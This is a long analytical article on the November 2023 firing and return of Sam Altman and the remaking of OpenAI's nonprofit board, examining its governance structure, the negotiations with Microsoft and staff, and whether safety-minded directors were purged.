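# Was the remaking of OpenAI's board in 2023 and 2024 a purge of safety-minded directors?

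## What was OpenAI's board, and who sat on it before and after the crisis?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others. A nonprofit board kept control of it even after it took billions of dollars from investors. On 17 November 2023 that board fired Altman, who was then chief executive. Five days later he had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were giving up their seats. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. In March 2024 the board grew to seven members, including Altman, who regained his seat. Observers have disagreed ever since about whether this was a defeat for people who wanted OpenAI to put safety first or an overdue repair of a weak board. Much of the disagreement is about what the board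 was for and what it had the power to do.

### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI's parent organization was OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware charity. Its founding papers, which it sent to California's attorney general with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), dedicate it to funding AI research and technology for the public benefit. It has no shares, and none of its income or assets may privately benefit a director or anyone else.

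The founders came to think they would need billions of dollars, mostly for computing power, but a charity has no shares to sell to investors. So in March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" partnership named OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return of up to a fixed multiple of what they put in (100 times for the first round), and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

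*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes how the nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business through a small company it owned, OpenAI GP LLC. This company was the general partner of OpenAI LP, which gave it the power to manage the partnership. Outside investors and employees were limited partners, with a claim on profits but no say in management. OpenAI GP LLC also managed another subsidiary, OpenAI LLC, in which Microsoft held 49 percent and the partnership held the majority. Aprill and colleagues infer from a tax filing that the nonprofit's own share of the partnership was half or less, but its control came from the right to manage and did not depend on the size of its stake.

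Everyone who invested in the partnership signed an agreement that its obligation to OpenAI's Charter, the organisation's published statement of principles, came before their returns. The subsidiary's operating agreement included a warning that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School, but got no seat on the nonprofit's board. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, pointed out that investors, unlike shareholders of an ordinary company, could not vote the directors out either. They did have other leverage, and Microsoft had the most because it supplied OpenAI's computing power.

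The rules also allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

Very few firms have tried anything like this. In a critical study of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, Fried and Reiter (2026) call people in this position "self-appointed mission guardians" who decide how much profit investors must forgo. They found one precedent, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's under Unilever, and judge that it failed.

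### What the directors owed, and to whom

OpenAI's Charter includes the line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, but humanity cannot go to court to enforce one. Legally, the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit corporation in light of its charitable purposes, as Aprill and colleagues explain. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm that drew lessons from the crisis for other boards, likewise started from the point that these were still directors of a nonprofit with the ordinary duties of the office. One of those duties is loyalty, which typically requires freedom from conflicts of interest. In practice, a director who saw a conflict between the mission and the investors' returns had to side with the mission.

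Hardly anyone could hold the directors to their obligations. Delaware's attorney general could step in, though Aprill and colleagues thought the state "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits. California's attorney general might have some authority over assets in that state. Otherwise, Delaware allows only a charity's members to sue on its behalf, and OpenAI's members were its directors. The directors also had the power to determine when the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* notes. AGI is roughly an AI system that can do most of the work people do.

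### How a majority could act without warning

OpenAI's directors chose and dismissed one another. Under the January 2016 bylaws, every director was automatically a "member" of the corporation, and only members could elect directors, remove them with or without cause, or change the bylaws. They could do this without a meeting or notice if as many members signed a written consent as would be needed to win a vote with everyone present. On a board of six, that meant four signatures.

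Dismissing the chief executive was slightly harder. The board could remove any officer with or without cause, but a special meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director by telephone or electronic message, and the board could act without a meeting only if all its directors agreed in writing. A majority of four could still dismiss him without warning by first signing the removal of the other two directors. The four would then be the whole board and could dismiss him by unanimous written agreement.

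This is an inference from the 2016 text, and the four directors may have proceeded differently. The text may also have changed by 2023. It caps the board at seven, but OpenAI had eight directors in 2019. It also makes the president the chief executive, but in 2023 Brockman was president and Altman was chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that trial documents in Musk's lawsuit against Altman indicate that a simple majority of the nonprofit board could fire the chief executive until October 2025. This supports the inference from the 2016 text that a bare majority was enough, but only weakly, because Shopifreaks is an e-commerce news site reporting at second hand.

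### From nine directors to six

In 2019 the board had eight directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were on the staff, and D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis came from outside. In 2021 Helen Toner replaced Karnofsky, and Will Hurd, a former Texas congressman, joined as a ninth director. Hurd, Zilis and Hoffman left during 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, and nobody replaced them. Zilis was a director at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. Hoffman was the co-founder of LinkedIn, and his charitable foundation had been an early investor in the partnership.

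The four directors who turned against Altman were a majority of the six-member board. If the three departed directors had still been on it, the board would have had nine members, and the four would have needed at least one of those three to reach a majority of five.

The six who remained are the old board:

- Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive. He had testified to the US Congress about the dangers of AI.
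- Greg Brockman, co-founder, president of the company and chairman of the board.
- Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist. From July 2023 he also co-led a research team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people.
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and earlier at Facebook.
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and adjunct senior management scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.
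- Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She had earlier worked on AI policy at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and in October 2023 she co-wrote a report which argued, among other things, that the release of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to hurry their safety reviews.

Toner was thus the only director whose main job was AI policy, and Sutskever was the only one doing technical safety research. Three of the six directors were employees and three were outsiders. On the day of the firing, OpenAI stated that a majority of its board was independent. This was true of the four directors who remained without Altman and Brockman, but not of the six-member board.

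### Five days in November

The directors voted on Thursday 16 November, according to a later retrospective, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The crisis became public the next day.

- 17 November: OpenAI (2023) announces that Altman is out as chief executive and director because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. Brockman loses the chairmanship and resigns from the company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has had about a minute's warning.
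- 18 November: The directors discuss bringing Altman back.
- 19 November: The talks fail, and the board hires Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as the next interim chief executive. Microsoft announces that Altman and Brockman will lead a new AI research team there.
- 20 November: More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees threaten to quit unless the board reinstates Altman and resigns. Sutskever changes sides.
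- 21 to 22 November: Late on Tuesday night in California, early Wednesday in New York, OpenAI announces an agreement in principle. Altman will return as chief executive under a new board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, as Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, reported.

Five of the six members of the old board therefore left within a week. The other directors removed Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, and the dispute over a purge is about these three.

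### Three boards

At the end of November, Altman and Taylor confirmed the arrangement in messages to staff. They called the three directors the "initial board" and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair. Summers had been US Treasury Secretary. The three were to recruit more directors, improve the governance structure and arrange a review of the firing. The law firm WilmerHale conducted the review. Taylor (2023) wrote on X that he meant to step away once the transition was complete.

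On 8 March 2024 OpenAI expanded its board, adding Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Altman rejoined the same day (OpenAI 2024).

| Director | Old board (16 November 2023) | Initial board (end of November 2023) | Expanded board (from 8 March 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
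| Adam D'Angelo | Member | Stayed | Stayed |
| Sam Altman | Member | Left | Rejoined |
| Greg Brockman | Chair | Left | – |
| Ilya Sutskever | Member | Left | – |
| Tasha McCauley | Member | Left | – |
| Helen Toner | Member | Left | – |
| Bret Taylor | – | Joined as chair | Stayed as chair |
| Larry Summers | – | Joined | Stayed |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | – | – | Joined |
| Nicole Seligman | – | – | Joined |
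| Fidji Simo | – | – | Joined |
| Number of directors | 6 | 3 | 7 |

D'Angelo is the only person who appears in all three columns without a break. He had voted to fire Altman, so the settlement did not remove every director who had done so. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation in a restructuring in October 2025, and it still appoints the directors of the business beneath it. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eleven directors, of whom only D'Angelo and Altman were on the old board. Taylor is still chair.

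### The two readings

People interpret this table differently mostly because they disagree about safety governance. Safety governance is the power and willingness of a company's overseers to put the safety of its AI systems before growth or profit, including by removing its chief executive.

The purge reading is that Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats because they cared about safety, and that their removal ended effective safety oversight at OpenAI. The second claim could be true even if the first is false.

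On the professionalization reading, a board typical of large companies replaced an inexperienced and understaffed one. On this view, the three directors lost their seats because they mishandled the chief executive's dismissal, and their opinions about AI safety had little to do with it.

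## How did three directors lose their seats, and who chose their successors?

After Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley removed Altman and Brockman, the four of them were the whole board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Removing any of them now required signatures from three of the four. Even after Sutskever changed sides, Toner and McCauley could together block their own removal. They left anyway because Altman, Microsoft and the staff had made it very hard for them to stay.

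Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, made public many of the texts, emails and depositions (sworn pretrial testimony) about those five days. GeekWire, a technology news site, read more than 200 of the documents and noted that they are a partial record, since Musk's side picked them to support his claims.

### The deal that lapsed

The directors told Murati on Thursday night that they were about to fire Altman and put her in charge. They told Altman at noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November. Murati phoned Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before that. Microsoft therefore had more warning than early press reports suggested, but too little to act on. By the evening, Brockman, OpenAI's head of research Jakub Pachocki and a handful of other researchers had quit. Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole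 horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's testimony that she and other directors heard that the two men were phoning employees about an "evil coup".

On Saturday morning the directors were already talking to Altman. When Nadella texted him at 7:42 to ask whether he was free, Altman answered that he was on a call with the board. Altman said the directors had approached him, writing to Murati the next day that "they were the ones that asked".

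The Verge reported at the time that Altman was ambivalent about going back and would want significant changes, including a new board. Bloomberg News reported that he would return only if the board absolved him of wrongdoing. According to The Verge, the directors agreed in principle on Saturday to resign and take him back, but they missed the deadline for doing so.

It is not entirely clear why they missed it, but the most likely sticking point was who would replace them. On Sunday morning, Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration" and wanted until the end of the day, according to trial exhibits transcribed in *Directionally very bad*, from the newsletter Internal Tech Emails. Altman added that he and Nadella had refused the delay and that it was time to prepare "plan b". By then, investors including Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Tiger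 Global were pressing for Altman's return. Some of them had drawn up a list of possible directors, and Bloomberg reported that Taylor was on it.

By Sunday evening the directors had turned against the deal. Murati, who was dealing with them, texted Altman that they had explained why he could not be chief executive and wanted somebody new in the job that night. Altman offered to walk away if that would help, asked to come in and talk, and asked whether the directors would accept Microsoft buying OpenAI outright. Murati replied that they did not care if everyone quit, but would not accept "your hand on agi". Her texts are weak evidence of what the directors thought, because she was summarizing a tense meeting and wanted Altman back.

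The directors hired Emmett Shear that night. Two other technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, had reportedly turned the job down, and Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had refused to discuss merging the two companies. Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, would not support the directors. She asked Nadella to join their meeting and wrote to him, "I'm not putting my name on this", apparently about the change of chief executive. Altman was an employee again for part of that Sunday because Murati had rehired him, and according to her texts D'Angelo knew it.

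### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft had prepared an alternative before the talks failed. On Saturday evening Nadella passed Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith's team had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them as soon as the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that taking in OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI. Nadella later confirmed the figure in his deposition. The money would have matched the employees' pay and the equity that OpenAI had promised them but that they did not yet own.

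Late on Sunday, after Shear's appointment was settled, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. On Monday, Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that Altman and Brockman "now work for Microsoft", but both were back at OpenAI before the end of the week.

In his deposition, Nadella called hiring OpenAI's staff "definitely not my preferred thing", but said the worst outcome would have been for them to go to a competitor. He also testified, as GeekWire reported, that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" for technology it might otherwise have developed itself, so the offer was expensive for Microsoft. But Toner told the court that Microsoft's readiness to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else "changed the calculus for us" about how best to serve the nonprofit's mission, according to California Insider's *Microsoft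 CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*.

An exchange between the directors and OpenAI's executives helps to explain why. In sworn testimony from October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), Sutskever said the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied with something to the effect that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever remembered her putting it even more directly. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that point his own answer was "definitely" no.

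Toner's remark made sense as a bargaining position, though people have often quoted it as proof of recklessness. The directors had no duty to keep a business alive if they thought it had become dangerous. It is also hard to pressure directors with resignations if they would rather see the company collapse than hand it to someone they distrust.

Microsoft's offer took that position away. If 700 people had moved to Microsoft, they would have kept building the same kind of systems, on the same computers and under the same leader, only without a board that had a duty to put the mission before profit. If OpenAI had then collapsed, the directors would have lost their influence without slowing the work. Toner's reported testimony is less detailed than this, but this is the natural reading of it.

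### The employees' letter

While the Sunday meeting was still going on, Altman had asked Murati, "Should team send letter to board now?" She thought it would make no difference. Just before midnight she wrote that she had considered his proposal and was "on board". Altman called it the best chance of getting the company back and keeping its people. If it failed, he added, "we have a new thing and the compute and the ip", meaning Microsoft's computing power and rights to the technology. He wrote that she and her colleagues needed a petition in which everybody said they would quit and join.

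At 1:16 on Monday morning Murati asked Nadella to confirm, for the petition, that Microsoft had assured all the staff of jobs in its new subsidiary at the same compensation. She explained that the organizers were taking this out of the public document and would tell people privately. Nadella confirmed it at 7:10. By then Murati had told Scott that nearly 500 people had signed, including Sutskever, and that she and her colleagues would release the letter soon if the directors did not resign immediately. In the end 745 of about 770 employees signed, or 97 percent.

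The texts show that the revolt was at least partly organized. Altman proposed the petition, senior executives ran it, and Microsoft guaranteed the signers' jobs. But the letter was not simply his invention. Employees had been resigning or threatening to since Friday, two days before he suggested it, and no executive team could have talked 97 percent of a workforce into signing against its will overnight. We cannot tell from the exhibits how many people signed out of loyalty, for money, or because everyone around them was signing.

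Employees with a stake in OpenAI had a direct financial reason to want Altman back. Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and staff at a private company can usually sell their shares only when an investor makes such an offer. The Information reported that Altman's removal had put the sale at risk, and later that the sale would go ahead after his return. Threatening to leave also carried little risk, because the sale could proceed if the directors gave in, and Microsoft had offered the same pay if they refused.

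This shows that the signers had an incentive, but not that they signed because of it. Asked about the Saturday after the firing, Sutskever testified that he had not been concerned about losing his equity. According to Fortune (2026), he said he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. That fits his account of his disagreement with Toner.

### The settlement

Shear spent Tuesday 21 November talking to the remaining directors, and Altman kept Microsoft informed. At 9:33 that evening Murati texted Scott that they had a deal, with some details still to complete. The deal's main terms were as follows.

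| Party | Gained | Gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman | Their jobs, and the departure of three of the four directors who had voted against them | Their board seats; Altman also accepted an inquiry in place of the exoneration he had reportedly demanded |
| Toner and McCauley | The inquiry, a board without Altman or Brockman, and a colleague who stayed on it | Their seats and the dismissal itself |
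| Sutskever | Talks about continuing his work at OpenAI | His seat |
| D'Angelo | His seat | The dismissal, and his majority on the board |
| Microsoft | A partner with its staff intact, and a non-voting observer on the board | Any immediate prospect of a vote |
| Employees | Altman's return and a share sale that could go ahead | Very little |

Altman seems to have given up his board seat late in the talks. On Tuesday morning he was still describing a board of five. Nadella asked him whether it would consist of Summers, one other person "and you three", which makes sense only if Altman was to be a member. By the evening the plan was for a board of three that did not include him.

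This was the old directors' most important gain, but it lasted less than four months. The day after the deal, Fortune (2023) relayed a report by The Verge that the initial board would create a larger one, and that both Altman and Microsoft wanted seats on it. Altman regained his seat in March 2024.

Microsoft never got a full seat. A week after the settlement, Meyer (2023) relayed reports in *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals* that the enlarged board would have no place for Microsoft or other investors. Microsoft instead got an observer, who can usually attend meetings and read the board's papers but cannot vote. It gave up the observer's seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were looking into its relationship with OpenAI.

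### Resigned, removed or bargained out

Reporters still use different words for what happened to the three directors. The Mendocino Voice wrote that McCauley "resigned", and Fortune described her and Toner as ousted. Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever to confirm that the board had eventually "agreed to resign" and restore Altman, and Sutskever said yes.

For Toner and McCauley, "negotiated exit" is the most accurate term. Nobody had the votes to remove them, and they got terms in return for leaving. Altman acknowledged as much afterwards when he thanked them and D'Angelo "for working with us to come to this solution". Calling it simply a resignation would hide the extreme pressure they were under. Nearly the whole workforce had told them to go, and OpenAI's largest investor had offered to employ everyone who left.

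Sutskever's departure was closer to an ordinary resignation. By Monday morning he, himself a director, had signed a letter demanding that the directors resign, so he had publicly agreed to give up his seat before the final terms existed. But there is no sign that he had much say in those terms. Altman and Taylor did not name him among the people they credited with reaching the agreement, and Altman told staff in a message that Sutskever would "no longer serve on the board". It is unknown whether he could have stayed if he had asked to.

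### How the names came up

Much of the haggling over new directors took place that Tuesday in a group text between Altman and Microsoft's executives. The first public version had the unsuccessful candidates' names blacked out. A fuller copy came out during Nadella's testimony in May 2026, and GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reported many of the names.

Altman was asking for Microsoft's opinion, sometimes in words close to a request for permission ("would [name] be ok with you?"). Scott's "strong, strong no" was for Diane Greene, a former chief executive of Google Cloud. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a games executive and investor, but dropped the idea after Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon, where he had been on the board for 14 years. Nadella admitted in court that he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their links to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI.

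The executives suggested many candidates of their own. Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Ursula Burns, a former head of Xerox. Smith recommended Anne Sweeney, who had run Disney's television business, and Leslie Kilgore, formerly of Netflix. Scott's longer list included the president of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and a co-chair of Human Rights Watch. He also offered, not very seriously, to leave Microsoft for six months and serve on the board himself.

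None of these people joined the initial board. By the evening Altman was proposing Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor in charge of the investigation into the firing. Smith disliked the idea of Summers, whom he called "so mercurial", and warned Altman, "Your future would be decided by Larry". Altman replied that he would accept it "given my conversations with him". Altman also called the arrangement "bullshit" and said he wanted to save the company. He asked whether Microsoft could live with the arrangement, and Nadella asked for Summers's number.

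So Altman had discussed the position with Summers, or at least talked to him, before Summers joined the board, where he would help to judge Altman's conduct. According to Internal Tech Emails, Altman also texted Nadella and Taylor on 19 November, two days before the settlement. After the settlement, Altman thanked Taylor and Summers, along with the former director Will Hurd and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, for having "put their lives on hold" during the crisis. Taylor and Summers had therefore both played some part in the dispute before they became directors.

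Altman and the old directors seem to have settled on the names together, while Altman checked them with Microsoft, so he did not simply pick his own judges. He wrote about the three-man board as if he could barely accept it. It left him without a seat and kept D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him. The names also needed the old directors' votes. Their side of the discussion is missing from the group text, so their part in choosing Taylor and Summers is harder to trace than Altman's.

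GeekWire described Microsoft's part as "something closer to a shadow veto", which fits Greene and Gordon but not Summers, who got a seat over Smith's objection. Nadella said in his defence that Altman had started the conversation and that the board was free to ignore Microsoft's views. That was formally true, but Altman was about to return to a company that ran on Microsoft's computers, so he was unlikely to propose somebody Nadella had just turned down.

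Microsoft's suggestions may have had some influence later, since Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined the expanded board in March 2024. There is no evidence that she was appointed because of his suggestion, and neither Seligman nor Simo is among the people GeekWire lists from the texts.

Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem and had wanted a board with enough "maturity" to ensure OpenAI did not "blow up". A week after these texts, Taylor promised the staff a board whose experience would range "from technology to safety to policy". When Microsoft and Altman went through possible directors, they had discussed temperament, business experience and ties to competitors.

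### Could any board have held out?

Many people have concluded that the old board was bound to lose, whatever its formal rights. Murati's testimony is among the strongest evidence. She told the court in 2026 that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had feared "the company completely blowing up", as The Standard's *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reported. She was in a better position to know than almost anyone, but she was also one of the people organizing the threat to leave, so she was helping to create part of the danger she described.

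Other evidence besides her word supports the argument. OpenAI's researchers could credibly threaten to leave because Microsoft owned the equipment they used and had offered them a place where they could keep using it. Under the 2019 deal, Microsoft had exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology. In the texts that have been made public, nobody at Microsoft threatens to cut off the computing power, and its offer to the staff made such a threat unnecessary. Other employers were interested in the researchers too. On Monday Murati begged Nadella for a public show of unity because she was afraid of losing researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

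The directors' legal position was also weaker than the bylaws suggest. They could choose a chief executive because the nonprofit had the right to manage the business, and no court or investor overturned their choice. But according to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, Microsoft's investment gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure. These decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. A Microsoft executive testified that the rights applied when OpenAI later converted its business into a public benefit corporation, so they had evidently not lapsed by November 2023.

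Firing Altman is not on the reported list of decisions that need Microsoft's agreement, so the directors could do it without asking. Merging with Anthropic or winding up the business would probably have required that agreement. Both were ways to keep OpenAI's technology out of Altman's hands, and Microsoft had strong reasons to refuse.

But the old board also made serious mistakes. The directors told the public almost nothing beyond one phrase about Altman's lack of candour. Nadella testified that he never got a more specific explanation, and he dismissed the affair as "amateur city". Murati also pressed the directors for a fuller justification. According to her own texts, they took her through their reasons on Sunday evening, two days after they had put her in charge. They had not made sure beforehand that she would back them, and she was soon working to reverse their decision. They asked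 Altman back on Saturday and rejected him on Sunday, which must have made it hard for employees to believe that the reasons for firing him were grave. They also acted while a large share sale was pending, when the staff had most to lose.

Before the vote, Sutskever had sent the other three a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, but much of it was unsuitable for publication. Most of the screenshots came from Murati, so releasing them would have exposed the executive the board's plan depended on. Sutskever had also not checked some of what she told him with the people involved. He said in his deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters".

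The directors had a reason for their secrecy. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, would "find a way to make them disappear". The fear had some basis, given how quickly Altman rallied the staff, investors and Microsoft once he did find out. Consulting Microsoft or the senior executives in advance would have risked a leak. But that risk does not explain why the directors stayed silent after the firing. At noon on Friday they had nothing left to hide from Altman, and they had most of a weekend to make their case before the letter circulated.

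The evidence therefore does not establish that no board could have held out, though by Monday morning this one could not. One of its members had defected, hundreds of employees had signed the letter, and Microsoft had promised to match their pay, so the remaining directors could do little but bargain over terms. The outcome was much less settled on Friday afternoon, when only a few people had resigned and Microsoft's subsidiary did not yet exist. Directors who had a public explanation ready and an interim chief executive willing to defend it would have faced a smaller revolt. But they would still have needed Microsoft, whose chief executive wanted above all to keep OpenAI's staff together, and most of the staff wanted Altman.

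## Were the directors removed because they cared about safety?

A concern for safety could have led to Sutskever, Toner and McCauley losing their seats in two ways. The people who pushed them out may have objected to their views, or those views may have led the three to fire Altman, and they then lost their seats in the bargaining that followed because of the firing. In the second case, safety would be part of the explanation even if nobody who wanted them gone objected to their views. So it matters why the directors fired Altman, what he had quarrelled with them about beforehand, and whether their views on safety explain who left better than anything else does.

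### The charges and the replies

OpenAI's announcement of 17 November said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered the directors' work. It did not mention safety. Three days later Shear wrote on X that he had checked the reasons before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear had a motive to play safety down, because he was trying to calm employees who were about to leave for Microsoft. But Toner gave a similar account when she left the board. She wrote that the decision had been about the directors' ability to supervise the company, and denied that they had wanted to slow OpenAI's work.

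She added little in public over the next six months, apart from an interview in which she described a company lawyer's pressure on her as intimidation (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). In May 2024 she talked at length on a podcast, *The TED AI Show*. She accused Altman of "outright lying to the board", to the point where the four directors could no longer believe what he told them (Transformer, *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*). She also said that executives had described the culture he created as "psychological abuse" (Zeff, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*). Her main examples of dishonesty towards the board were the launch of ChatGPT, a venture fund Altman owned, and inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

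The ChatGPT story got the most attention. Toner said the directors had no advance notice of the launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter, as reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). According to a summary by the technology site The Decoder, Taylor and Summers replied for the new board that OpenAI had released the underlying model, GPT-3.5, eight months earlier, that ChatGPT was only a research project, and that nobody could have foreseen its commercial success.

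That is a good answer to the suggestion that the launch was reckless, but a weaker one to Toner's actual complaint that a company's board should hear about its products before the public does. Still, if OpenAI's staff thought of ChatGPT as a minor release, Altman's failure to tell the board looks more like carelessness than concealment.

The fund was the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Toner said Altman never told the board that he owned it, although he constantly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI said that, because of its unusual structure, putting the fund in his name was the easiest way to get it started. That does not explain why he would not have told the board. Financial interests mattered more on this board than on most, because a director with a stake in the partnership could lose his vote. Owning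 the fund was not the same as owning part of the partnership, but the directors could not judge whether the difference mattered without knowing about the fund. The dispute was not directly about the safety of AI systems.

### Three enhancements and one approval

Toner's complaint about safety processes bears most directly on motive. Its clearest example dates from the winter of 2022, a few months before the release of GPT-4, the model that later ran ChatGPT. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft committee, the Deployment Safety Board, reviewed new models and features before launch. Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

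The directors did not test models or sit on the committee. They learned about safety reviews mostly from the chief executive, and a director who heard that all three enhancements had passed would have had no reason to ask more. The two unapproved enhancements may have been harmless, and the committee might have approved them later, but in the meantime the directors were relying on a check that had not happened.

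The directors' complaint was about Altman's honesty, and it was serious because the subject was safety. If he had told them that one enhancement had passed and two had not, there would probably have been no dispute, since there is no sign that Toner or anyone else on the board wanted to stop the other two. If he had instead misinformed them about an office lease, they would have been annoyed, but they would hardly have made it part of a case for dismissing him.

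A single wrong statement like this could also be an honest mistake, as Altman might have confused approvals he expected with approvals he already had. The directors' case depended on several such episodes, and two others involved the same committee.

In one of them, Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the committee had evaluated it. The directors' complaint against Altman was that he had not told them. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified about the release in 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but wanted OpenAI "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". The directors' reasoning about the approvals was similar, since they worried about what would happen when a later, more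 dangerous model came up for review.

The other episode involved GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI announced in November 2023. Musk's lawyer argued at trial that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was a paid expert for Musk's side, and The Mendocino Voice noted that he was giving his opinion on facts the lawyer had asked him to assume.

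The evidence for those facts is thin. Sutskever had included the episode in his memo under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", which refers to Jason Kwon, one of OpenAI's senior lawyers, and the Deployment Safety Board. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he told OpenAI's lawyer that he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB. He also said that he had only thought he knew whether Altman was for or against sending it there, and that he had learned this secondhand.

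The story of the three enhancements is stronger because Toner found the discrepancy herself, though it also comes from the directors' side of the dispute. Altman has answered accusations like these with a general denial. He told the jury in May 2026 that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

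### What Sutskever wrote down

Sutskever assembled the fullest written case against Altman. He testified to a 52-page memo about Altman and a separate one about Brockman. The blogger thezvi, drawing on an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the material at seventy pages in *OpenAI #16*, probably counting both memos.

Sutskever wrote the memo about Altman partly at another director's prompting. He had been talking to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley about Altman's conduct, and one of them, "most likely" D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

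Most of the episodes that OpenAI's lawyer took him through in his deposition were about how Altman managed people:

- Altman had told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.
- He had retaliated, subtly, after Murati gave him critical feedback.
- He had set Murati against Daniela Amodei, who later left and co-founded OpenAI's rival Anthropic with her brother Dario.
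- He had neither accepted nor rejected Dario Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired.
- Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour.

The item about Dario Amodei is the hardest to fit into a story about a safety faction. Amodei went on to lead a company that presents itself as the more cautious developer, but Sutskever thought Amodei's conditions were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

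The Y Combinator item shows how weak some of the evidence was. Sutskever got it from Murati, who got it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The memo also suggested people for the directors to talk to, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up.

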